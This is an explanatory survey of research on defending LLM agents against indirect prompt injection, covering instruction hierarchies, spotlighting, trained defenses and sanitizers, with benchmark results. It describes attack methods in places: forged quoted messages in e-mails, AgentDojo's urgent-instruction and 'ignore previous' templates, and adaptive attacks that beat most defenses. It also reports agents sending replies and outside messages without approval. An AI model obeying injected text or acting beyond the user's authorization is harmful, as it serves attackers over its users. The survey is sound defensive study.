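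The police order illustrates the distinction between using words and mentioning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation notes that logic teachers used to warn against confusing the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how language software can make this mistake, classifying posts as hate speech when they quote it only to rebut it. The paper also notes that informal writing often lacks quotation marks. Quotation marks would offer little protection even if everyone used them, because a stranger can type them too. A website can encode a stranger's quotation marks so that they don't affect the markup, but no similar operation stops a quoted sentence from affecting a reader.

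Grammatical form does influence language models. *Imperative Interference* (2026) found that the same content affected a model differently depending on the language, and attributed this to the imperative's force varying between languages. A rule based on the imperative would therefore not even reliably describe what models respond to.

### Who says it, to whom, and for what task

Austin (1962) described a conventional procedure that includes "the uttering of certain words by certain persons in certain circumstances", so the words are only one part of it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when the user types it but may be an attack when it appears in a document.

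Whether a request is an instruction to the model also depends on whom it addresses. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated e-mail client whose model was told to summarize messages and never act on requests inside them. In one message, a colleague named Daniel announced a team event and asked for a quick confirmation. The model sent the confirmation. Daniel meant no harm and had made a real request, but he had addressed it to the user.

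To test how much depends on the task, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business e-mails that differed in a single clause. The clause was either a claim that the user's assistant already had permission to send an acknowledgment or just a statement that an automatic reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, classified the e-mails without access to the user's request. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

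Meta trained these detectors to find typical attack phrases, and the e-mails contained none, so the test was hard for them. A better detector could learn to recognize claims of permission, but it still could not determine from the e-mail whether a claim was true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the e-mails to an agent. The agent should have replied if the user had asked it to confirm receipt, and sent nothing if the user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, replied in at least 97% of the cases where it should have. But it also replied in about half of the cases where it should have sent nothing (54.0% with the claim of permission and 49.8% without).

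### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion by considering how language models work. Defenses against SQL injection and XSS enforce a distinction between code and data that databases and browsers already make. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting attacks, training models to favor real instructions and highlighting data are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

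The article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that the risk can only be reduced. He therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do with ordinary software, and not to use a language model at all if they cannot accept the remaining risk. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

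The advice is sound, but the next-token argument shows only that nothing in the design guarantees a boundary. A model could still learn one, since predicting how a conversation continues often requires keeping track of who is speaking. How well models have learned such a boundary is an empirical question.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first formal measure. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability for each possible output. They then take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra instruction, and compare what happens when the probe is in one input or the other:

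`sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]`

*D* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and *E* is the average over many examples. If a model just joins its two inputs into one string, the probe's position makes no difference and the score is zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a telltale answer, which they call a witness. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Among the probes whose witness appears when they are in the instructions, the practical score is the share whose witness does not appear when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 probes as instructions and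 still answers 60 of those as data, its score is 20 / 80, or 25%. Utility here is the share of probes that the model answers when they are instructions.

They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 9,160 examples, with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for the smallest Gemma model from Google, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they were better at doing two tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues then tried to improve the scores. These are the averages for the seven models other than OpenAI's:

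| Measure | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuned models separated instructions from data well but became less able to follow real instructions. For GPT-4, a better prompt improved both measures, raising separation to 95.3% and utility to 96.6%. GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. It still answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

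The first set of scores is a somewhat unfair test of the models, because developers train them to follow instructions in the user's message. The probes were also harmless questions, so the scores do not show how well a model would resist an attacker. Because the experimenter decides which text is data, the measure tests whether a model follows a boundary set by an application. A model can do that even if natural language itself has no such boundary.

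### Marking the data

The simplest way to draw such a boundary is to change how the untrusted text looks. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call this spotlighting and describe three versions. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, as in `The^bill^is^due^on^Friday`.
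- Encoding converts the whole document to a code such as base64, which represents text as a series of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it.

The experiment used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. With encoding, GPT-3.5 performed much worse because it often decoded the text incorrectly, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

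All the attacks were variations on one simple idea, and the models date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the defenses would hold against a determined attacker today. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can type it to make the document appear to end early. They suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. With *N* possible characters and a marker of length *k*, the attacker's chance of guessing it is 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup>.

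Spotlighting by encoding resembles the encoding that protects web pages, but a browser only displays the encoded text, while a language model decodes the document to understand it and may then follow instructions it finds there. Hines and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly why spotlighting helps.

Hines and colleagues compare prompts to early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as the conversation. Using separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the control tones to make free calls. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) recall in *StruQ* that a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the right tone. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like to do the same for language models but see no straightforward way with current designs.

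### Reserved tokens and training

Chen and colleagues tried to build something close to a separate channel. In StruQ, an application supplies its prompt and its data separately, as it would with a parameterized query. A program then joins them with reserved separator tokens and deletes any copies of these tokens from the data. This filter is a denylist, but unlike most denylists it can be complete, because the developers invented the tokens.

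The model still has to learn what the separators mean. Chen and colleagues trained it on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct response ignored. After this training, all the hand-written attacks they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss of utility. Automated attacks succeeded more often. One that used the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

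*SecAlign* (2024) changed the training by pairing each input that contains an injected instruction with two responses, a good one that answers the real instruction and a bad one that answers the injected instruction. The model learns to prefer the good one. According to *May I have your Attention* (2025), this also reduced the success rate of the automated search to almost zero. But that paper presents a way to break defenses of this kind, using attacks tailored to the model's architecture.

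A later 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign also did badly on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired e-mails. When the user asked only for a summary, it sent a reply in 88.2% of cases with the claim of permission and 85.1% without it, far more often than the Llama model it was based on. On a set of 4,300 more conventional attacks written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the attacks to the user, compared with 89.8% for Llama. The system prompt in the paired test allowed the agent to act in some circumstances, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest may have conflicted with SecAlign's training. That is a reasonable explanation, but real agents often work under such conditional permissions.

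### Ranking the sources

An application usually has more than two sources of text, so Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking them in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, and proposed training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The original ranking had three levels, and OpenAI now uses four: system, developer, user and tool. Web pages and e-mails that an agent fetches belong to the tool level, which is the lowest.

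Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the set of responses that the instructions at level *i* allow, and let *B<sub>i</sub>* be the responses that are still acceptable after the model has considered levels 1 to *i*. Then:

`B_i = B_(i-1) ∩ C_i   if at least one response satisfies both`

`B_i = B_(i-1)         otherwise`

Suppose the developer requires answers in English, the user wants no more than 100 words, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in French. The user's limit narrows the choice of English responses. No English response could also satisfy the page's instruction, so the model ignores that instruction.

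This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but many requests in fetched documents don't conflict with any. If nobody had told the model to ignore such requests, Daniel's request for a confirmation would be compatible with a user's request for a summary, and the rule, taken literally, would let the model act on Daniel's request. Someone still has to decide which requests in an e-mail an agent may act on.

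Guo and colleagues trained the hierarchy by having one model write conflicting instructions while another learned to resist them, with a short program grading each response. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. Adding a second check on the model's output lowered the success rate to 7.1%.

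This is the best evidence that training can strengthen a boundary, because the attackers could adapt. Performance on everyday requests fell modestly, with the share of answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%. But the training tasks had to be simple enough for a program to grade, such as never revealing a PIN. A model that succeeds on them may still be unable to judge whether a refund has really been approved.

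Training also makes labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that when the surrounding software gives text a privileged label, the model gives that text more influence, so a labeling mistake becomes a security flaw. Even a correct label may not prevent the model from confusing one source with another. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal state to detect which source the model attributes a passage to. Text that sounded like a user's message still registered mostly as the user's even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

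### Separate embeddings

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the label inside the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally a word has the same embedding wherever it comes from. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and changes each pair like this:

`(a, b) → (-b, a)`

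Zverev and colleagues modified models so that the word "pay" has one embedding in an instruction and another in an e-mail. The software chooses the embedding based on the text's source, so nothing an attacker types can change the choice. The researchers then trained the modified models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

The ASIDE paper compared six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that used ASIDE with versions that used only separator tokens and a prompt. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in utility for most models. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard set of injected texts, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. The gains were uneven, and on one test the oldest Llama model became slightly more vulnerable.

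In models using ASIDE, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish data tokens from instruction tokens at the first layer, but the models still followed some injected instructions. Unlike a parameterized query, ASIDE only gives the model better information about which text is data, and the model still processes that text together with the instructions. The tests covered single exchanges, treated all outside text as data, and did not include attacks designed to defeat ASIDE.

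### Origin and meaning

Software that fetches an e-mail can mark the text as an e-mail with a separator, a role label or a rotated embedding. The mark cannot convey what the e-mail means for the task. An e-mail about a refund gets the same mark whether or not the department head approved the refund. An agent that ignores every claim in an e-mail will also ignore genuine approvals.

Origin becomes less clear inside a message, because people quote one another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write and refine e-mails to make an agent send a reply without permission. The most common successful method was to include a forged earlier message from the user. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had recognized a plain claim of permission as the sender's own, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's instruction. Labeling every message "e-mail" would have been correct, but it would not have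 shown who wrote the quoted text. The refined e-mails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals.

A single message can also contain requests that deserve different treatment. In another of their tests, which involved no attacker, a colleague's e-mail requested an internal task that the user had authorized, such as creating a ticket, and an unapproved message to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated in advance that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

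## How do sanitizers for natural language work?

Sanitizers for natural language process a document before an agent's main model reads it, so they can protect commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. English has no markup for instructions, so developers must find another way to decide what a sanitizer should remove. They have used whom a sentence addresses, whether it relates to the user's task, how it affects another model, and how closely it resembles known attacks.

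### Paraphrasing

In 2023, Neel Jain and colleagues proposed having a language model paraphrase untrusted text before the main model reads it. This can defeat attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, because a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce the string. But if the attack is an ordinary English sentence, a faithful paraphrase will contain the same request.

The paraphrasing model may also obey the injected instruction. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble et al., 2026) compared paraphrasing with other defenses and found that the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. Paraphrasing still seemed to do well at stopping attacks and preserving the user's task. The main model appeared secure because the instruction was gone by the time it read the text. Datta and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing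 could work if the paraphrasing model is isolated and has no tools. An HTML sanitizer on a server doesn't have this problem, because it can parse a script without running it.

### The attacks in AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most later sanitizers on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated e-mail, banking, travel and chat tasks. AgentDojo wraps each attacker's goal in a standard template, and the choice of template makes a large difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tried four templates on OpenAI's GPT-4o without a defense:

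| Template | What it adds to the attacker's request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 3.1% |
| Ignore previous | A command to disregard earlier instructions | 3.2% |
| Important instructions | An urgent message that puts the attacker's task before the user's | 42.2% |
| Tool knowledge | Details such as the user's identity or the model's version | 42.5% |

A filter that recognized only the last two templates would therefore do very well on this test.

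Another flaw in AgentDojo is that the injected text sometimes replaces information the agent needs. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the injection has overwritten the payment details. A perfect sanitizer could not recover those details, so utility under attack can be low even when the defense works.

### Deleting instructions addressed to an AI

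Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, describe a sanitizer that removes every instruction addressed to an AI, whether harmless or hostile, and keeps instructions addressed to people. It doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, and its developers could train it without examples of real attacks, which are hard to collect. They built it as follows:

1. They took 4,000 texts from two public datasets, one about using tools and one containing general instructions for language models.
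2. They had GPT-4 put tags around every passage that told an AI what to do. In checks of 100 samples per run, they found that it had mislabeled fewer than 5% on average.
3. They trained a much smaller model, with 279 million parameters, to label each token as part of such a passage or not.

When a tool returns text, the small model labels the tokens and the sanitizer deletes the ones marked as instructions. The model can only label text, not follow instructions, so an attacker cannot simply order it to let a passage through. When Das and colleagues used GPT-4 itself as the filter, an instruction got past it in an e-mail containing an order to skip certain passages.

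Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest bill from a print shop. In a three-sentence e-mail, the shop thanks the customer for the order, asks the customer to transfer $240 to a certain account by Friday, and tells any AI assistant that reads the e-mail to recommend the shop to its user. CommandSans should keep the first two sentences, which address the customer, and delete the third. The agent can still pay the bill. But if a fraudster had written the e-mail, CommandSans would probably keep the payment request too.

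Das and colleagues trained a second version, CommandSans*, on more than 5,000 additional artificial tool results with planted instructions. They tested both versions on AgentDojo with the "important instructions" template. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 34.7% to 5.8% with the first version and 3.5% with the second. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged an attack reduced the rate to zero. But it reduced utility in the absence of attacks from 69.1% to 7.2%, because it also stopped the agent on most harmless tasks.

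In its conference abstract, *CommandSans* calls its approach an "over-approximation" but states that it does not harm utility. This is true of the overall figures for GPT-4o, whose utility without an attack rose to 77.3% with the second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility fell from 79.4% to 68.0% with the first version and to 74.2% with the second.

The results for the travel tasks were also worse than the overall figures suggest. In those tasks, the first version raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 11.4% to 22.1%, and the second left it unchanged. Utility under attack fell from 64.3% to 38.6% with the first version and to 46.4% with the second.

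On BIPIA, another benchmark, the first version cut GPT-4o's overall attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%. On questions about program code, the rate barely changed, from 35.5% to 35.0%. The sanitizer had correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

### Deleting what a model would obey

*PISanitizer* describes a sanitizer that finds instructions by letting a helper model follow them. The helper, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, needs no extra training and has no tools.

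The method uses attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The model calculates these weights in a series of layers, each with several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. The sanitizer works in five steps:

1. It gives the helper the document and tells it to do whatever the document says.
2. The helper produces a single token of its answer.
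3. For each token *k* in the document, the sanitizer averages the attention it received over the *H* heads in each layer *l*, and keeps the highest of these averages:

`s_k = max over l of [ (1/H) × sum over h of a_k(l, h) ]`

4. It smooths the scores along the text and groups peaks that lie close together. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, it deletes the tokens in that group.
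5. It repeats the process until it finds nothing more to delete, up to a maximum of five passes.

In theory, an attacker faces a dilemma because the more strongly an instruction compels a model to obey, the more attention it should receive and the easier it should be to find.

The developers first tested the sanitizer on long documents, such as research papers, government reports and news articles. On one set of questions that required information from several documents, the attack success rate fell from 66% to 1%. The score for correct answers recovered from 0.24 to 0.59, the same as without an attack. On clean documents, the sanitizer deleted fewer than one token on average. When a document contained an injection, about a fifth of the text the sanitizer deleted was legitimate.

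Reports and news articles seldom contain instructions, but the messages and files that an agent handles often do. In AgentDojo, the sanitizer lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate from 48% to 3% and raised its utility under attack from 40% to 67%. Without an attack, however, utility fell from 82% to 71%. The developers found that 11 of the 13 cases in which the sanitizer hurt utility contained benign instructions essential to the task, such as a request to transfer money to a particular bank account.

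The print shop's e-mail could cause the same problem. The helper isn't told that the user wants to pay the bill, and the e-mail contains two instructions. Suppose the first pass deletes the sentence addressed to AI assistants. On the second pass, the payment request is the only instruction left, so it probably gets the most attention. If its score is above the threshold, the sanitizer deletes it too. The agent is left with a thank-you note and cannot pay the bill.

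*PISanitizer* suggests asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, or checking instructions against a security policy, so that the sanitizer only has to locate the instructions. Like any filter that deletes instructions, the sanitizer misses false statements, such as a claim that a malicious software package is the best one for a job.

### Rewriting and checking again

The main idea of Soft Instruction Control, another defense from 2025, is to sanitize text repeatedly. A language model looks for instructions in the incoming text and rewrites, masks or removes them. It then checks the new version the same way, so a later pass can catch what an earlier one missed. The loop ends when the text appears clean or after a fixed number of rounds. If the text still contains instructions after the last round, the agent stops.

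Soft Instruction Control checks its own output, unlike the web sanitizers that deleted forbidden tags in a single pass, but it still relies on a language model to recognize instructions. It also stops the agent if any instructions remain, which is unnecessary when those instructions are legitimate.

### Copying the text without the injection

The payment request in the print shop's e-mail is useful because the user has asked the agent to pay the bill. A sanitizer is more likely to keep the right sentence if it has the user's instruction, so Wang and colleagues give DataFilter both the instruction and the untrusted text. DataFilter is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and writes out the whole text again without the injection.

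An early version did not receive the user's instruction. It reduced every attack's success rate on AgentDojo to zero, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. This hurt utility because AgentDojo contains legitimate instructions, such as a to-do list for the week in an e-mail.

To train the final version, Wang and colleagues used about 19,000 examples from a public dataset called Alpaca. Each example has an instruction *u*, such as a request for a summary, and some data *x*. They took the instruction *u'* and data *x'* from a second example and inserted them into the first as a simulated attack:

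`DataFilter receives:     u  and  x + u' + x'`

`DataFilter should write: x`

The inserted text went at the beginning in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the other 60%. Other examples contained no attack, and DataFilter had to copy their data unchanged.

A sanitizer that writes its output, rather than only deleting words, can add text that was not in the original. In early experiments, DataFilter sometimes removed an injection and then generated a continuation instead of copying the rest of the document. Wang and colleagues trained it on texts that broke off abruptly, so it learned to stop where the legitimate text stopped. It also sometimes repeated the text endlessly, so they added a special token to mark the end. Tools often return structured data with named fields, and DataFilter processes each field separately because rewriting everything at once sometimes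 broke the format.

DataFilter reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 42.2% to 0.2% for the "important instructions" template, and the rate was at most 1.2% for any of the four templates. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, but utility under the "important instructions" attack rose from 46.7% to 72.5%. Filtering added an estimated half a second per task.

DataFilter performs poorly when the user's instruction is very long, so developers may have to extract a shorter version of it. It also performs poorly on long documents, according to tests in *PISanitizer*. In one test with no attack, a model had to match a summary to one of 30 encyclopedia paragraphs. It was always right without a defense but scored 33% after DataFilter had processed the text. *PISanitizer* presents a competing method designed for long documents, so the comparison favors that method. But a drop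 of this size suggests that DataFilter lost a lot of legitimate text.

### Dropping sentences that do not fit the task

Datta and colleagues designed SONAR, which also uses the user's instruction but doesn't generate any text. It relies on a ready-made natural language inference model, which estimates the probabilities that one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither.

SONAR splits the document into sentences. For each sentence *S<sub>i</sub>* and the user's instruction *I*, it calculates two values:

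`a_i = P(I supports S_i) − P(I contradicts S_i)`

`c_i = P(S_i contradicts I)`

If the user wants a summary of a company report, a sentence about revenue neither supports nor contradicts that instruction, so both values should be close to zero. A sentence that tells the model to abandon the summary should have a negative *a<sub>i</sub>* and a high *c<sub>i</sub>*. SONAR combines the two values into a score:

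`q_i = z(c_i) + z(−a_i)`

Here *z* is the distance from the document's average, measured in standard deviations, so a sentence stands out if it is unusual for that document. SONAR marks a sentence as suspicious if its score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average or if it looks enough like a command. It then adds neighboring sentences that fit the user's instruction poorly or are closely connected to a suspicious sentence, deletes them all, and joins the rest.

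Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on 208 tasks from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, with a Llama model. The full method kept the attack success rate below 2% for each of the four standard kinds of attack. When it deleted only the suspicious sentences and left their neighbors, the rate for one kind rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

SONAR's results were weaker on the coding tasks in BIPIA, where the attack success rate was 15.0%, compared with 83.0% for an undefended model. Task fidelity, which measures how well the model sticks to the user's task, was only 44.7%. Datta and colleagues did not test SONAR on AgentDojo.

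SONAR almost always deletes something, even from a harmless document, because it removes the highest-scoring sentence when none stands out. On clean AlpacaFarm texts, this lowered task fidelity by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Datta and colleagues consider the loss negligible. But these texts average only 2.2 sentences, so deleting one often removes about half the text. Task fidelity deliberately ignores whether the answer is factually correct, so it may miss much of the damage.

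SONAR might also remove the print shop's payment request, even though the user gave an instruction to pay the bill. The request looks like a command, and SONAR marks commands as suspicious even if they agree with what the user wants.

### Deleting known forms

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, return to fixed rules. Their sanitizer uses no language model and needs no training. Its rules remove or replace several kinds of text:

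- imitations of the markers that separate speakers in a chat
- the part of a text enclosed in AgentDojo's standard attack template
- text that tells the agent what to do about its task or its answer, or dictates a tool call
- claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account

This is a denylist, so it can miss forms that its developers did not anticipate. It can also remove legitimate text. For example, a genuine notice that a company has changed banks would presumably match the last rule.

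Besides its sanitizer, SPILLWAY has a separate check on where each proposed action would send something. The check generally allows a recipient that the user has named, or one that a tool has returned in a dedicated field, such as the sender of an e-mail. If an address appears only in the body of a message, the check normally refuses it, however the message is worded. A language model can reconsider some refusals, so that the agent can, for example, send a report to an address given in meeting notes. But the model is not allowed to approve a recipient that appeared in text the sanitizer removed.

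Lim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's four kinds of workplace. They counted an attack as successful if it sent something to a recipient the user had never named. On average, SPILLWAY reduced the attack success rate from 30.5% to zero. Utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2% without an attack and rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack.

When one of the models ran with the recipient check but without the sanitizer, the attack success rate was still zero. Adding the sanitizer raised utility under attack by 10.5 percentage points in the chat tasks and 10.0 in the travel tasks. An agent that never reads the injected instruction doesn't waste effort on actions the check will refuse.

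The sanitizer also made it safer to have a model review refusals. Without it, the reviewing model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. The sanitizer removed the text containing that account, so the payment never reached the reviewing model.

### Comparing the scores

The table shows results for the four systems tested on AgentDojo. The first three rows are for GPT-4o, and the last is the average for SPILLWAY's three models. Each cell gives the figure without the defense, then with it.

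| Defense | Source | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans* | Das and colleagues | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% | 46.9% → 63.8% |
| DataFilter | Wang and colleagues | 42.2% → 0.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% | 46.7% → 72.5% |
| PISanitizer | *PISanitizer* | 48% → 3% | 82% → 71% | 40% → 67% |
| SPILLWAY | Lim and colleagues | 30.5% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 52.2% | 41.7% → 47.4% |

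The rows can't be ranked reliably. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 69.1% of the tasks in one study and about 82% in two others, so the researchers must have set up the model or the benchmark differently. Small differences in utility without an attack also mean little, because each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks is worth about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's results vary between runs even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. PISanitizer's loss of 11 points is easier to believe than most other changes in that column because its developers examined the individual cases and found the missing instructions.

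Some of the low attack success rates are also less impressive than they look, because the developers used AgentDojo's attacks when building their filters. SPILLWAY has a rule for the template used in its main test, much as one hand-written web sanitizer deleted the test word `alert`. SPILLWAY's attack success rate of zero does not depend on this rule, since the recipient check alone achieved it in the only model tested that way. But the rule probably accounts for some of the utility the sanitizer recovered.

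CommandSans has a less obvious connection to AgentDojo. The prompt that told GPT-4 how to label the training texts included a worked example with AgentDojo's "important instructions" template. Das and colleagues also used tool results from AgentDojo to monitor the filter during development. Its AgentDojo score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles entirely unfamiliar attacks. This doesn't mean CommandSans merely memorized the template, and it also reduced attacks on other benchmarks.

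DataFilter provides better evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues trained it on examples from outside AgentDojo, using three simple kinds of simulated attack, and it still removed almost all of the "important instructions" and "tool knowledge" injections.

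## How well do these sanitizers hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the attack success rates that developers report for their sanitizers were measured on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker whose e-mail fails can reword it and try again. Web filters also stopped the attacks their developers anticipated, but tailored attacks got past Chrome's XSS Auditor for 73% of the DOM-based flaws in one collection.

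An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack until it works. Researchers have tested several sanitizers against such attackers, and most of the sanitizers did far worse than in their original tests.

### What fixed attacks measure

PromptArmor, a sanitizer that asks a language model to find injections and then deletes them, has scored very differently across tests. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it and measured at most 2.5% on the same benchmark, but up to 58.5% on a set of simpler tasks with a small Llama model. Datta and colleagues measured between 12.5% and 58.2%, depending on the kind of attack. No attacker adapted in any of these tests; the researchers just chose different texts and models.

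In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Rishika Bhagwatkar and colleagues test a very simple filter, a prompted language model that receives the user's task and each tool's output and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero, while utility without an attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. A companion filter, which strips private details from what the agent sends to its tools, left the attack success rate at 18.2% when used alone.

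The paper's abstract reports "perfect security" on four public benchmarks. That is too strong, since 16.3% of attacks still succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even if the tool does something harmless. They treat the good scores partly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found several other faults:

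- Agent Security Bench put the attacker's tools among those the agent had selected, whether or not the agent wanted them. Without this, the attack success rate against an undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- The same benchmark judges utility by which tools the agent calls, so an agent that calls every tool gets a perfect score.
- InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool outputs, does not measure utility at all.
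- One AgentDojo task requires the recipient's inbox to grow by exactly one message. An agent that sends the right message and one more fails.

Some of these faults make agents look more vulnerable than they are, so correcting a benchmark does not always make a defense look worse. But if the benchmark's attacks are weak, correcting its scoring won't show how well the defense resists stronger ones.

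### Twelve defenses and a larger budget

The most thorough adaptive test so far came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses:

- Three change the prompt. They include Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it.
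- Three train the model to resist attacks. They include StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign.
- Four are detectors, which block a text they consider dangerous: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two run a hidden check. DataSentinel tests whether a text distracts a model from a secret task, and MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions.

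Two of the 12 defenses mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and the other ten address prompt injection. None of the 12 removes or rewrites part of the text, so the study did not test sanitizers directly.

For most of the prompt injection tests, a language model generated attacks and revised them based on the results, up to 800 times per task. The results included the agent's response and, for detectors, the detector's confidence score. Against some other defenses, Nasr and colleagues trained a model to generate attacks and gave it the relevant section of each defense's paper. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, regardless of how much computation it took. In their view, a defense that fails after a day of attacks run on a GPU cluster is not secure.

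The table shows results on 80 AgentDojo test cases. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, which used Meta SecAlign. The last column covers only the cases in which an attack eventually worked.

| Defense | Kind | Utility without attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
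| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
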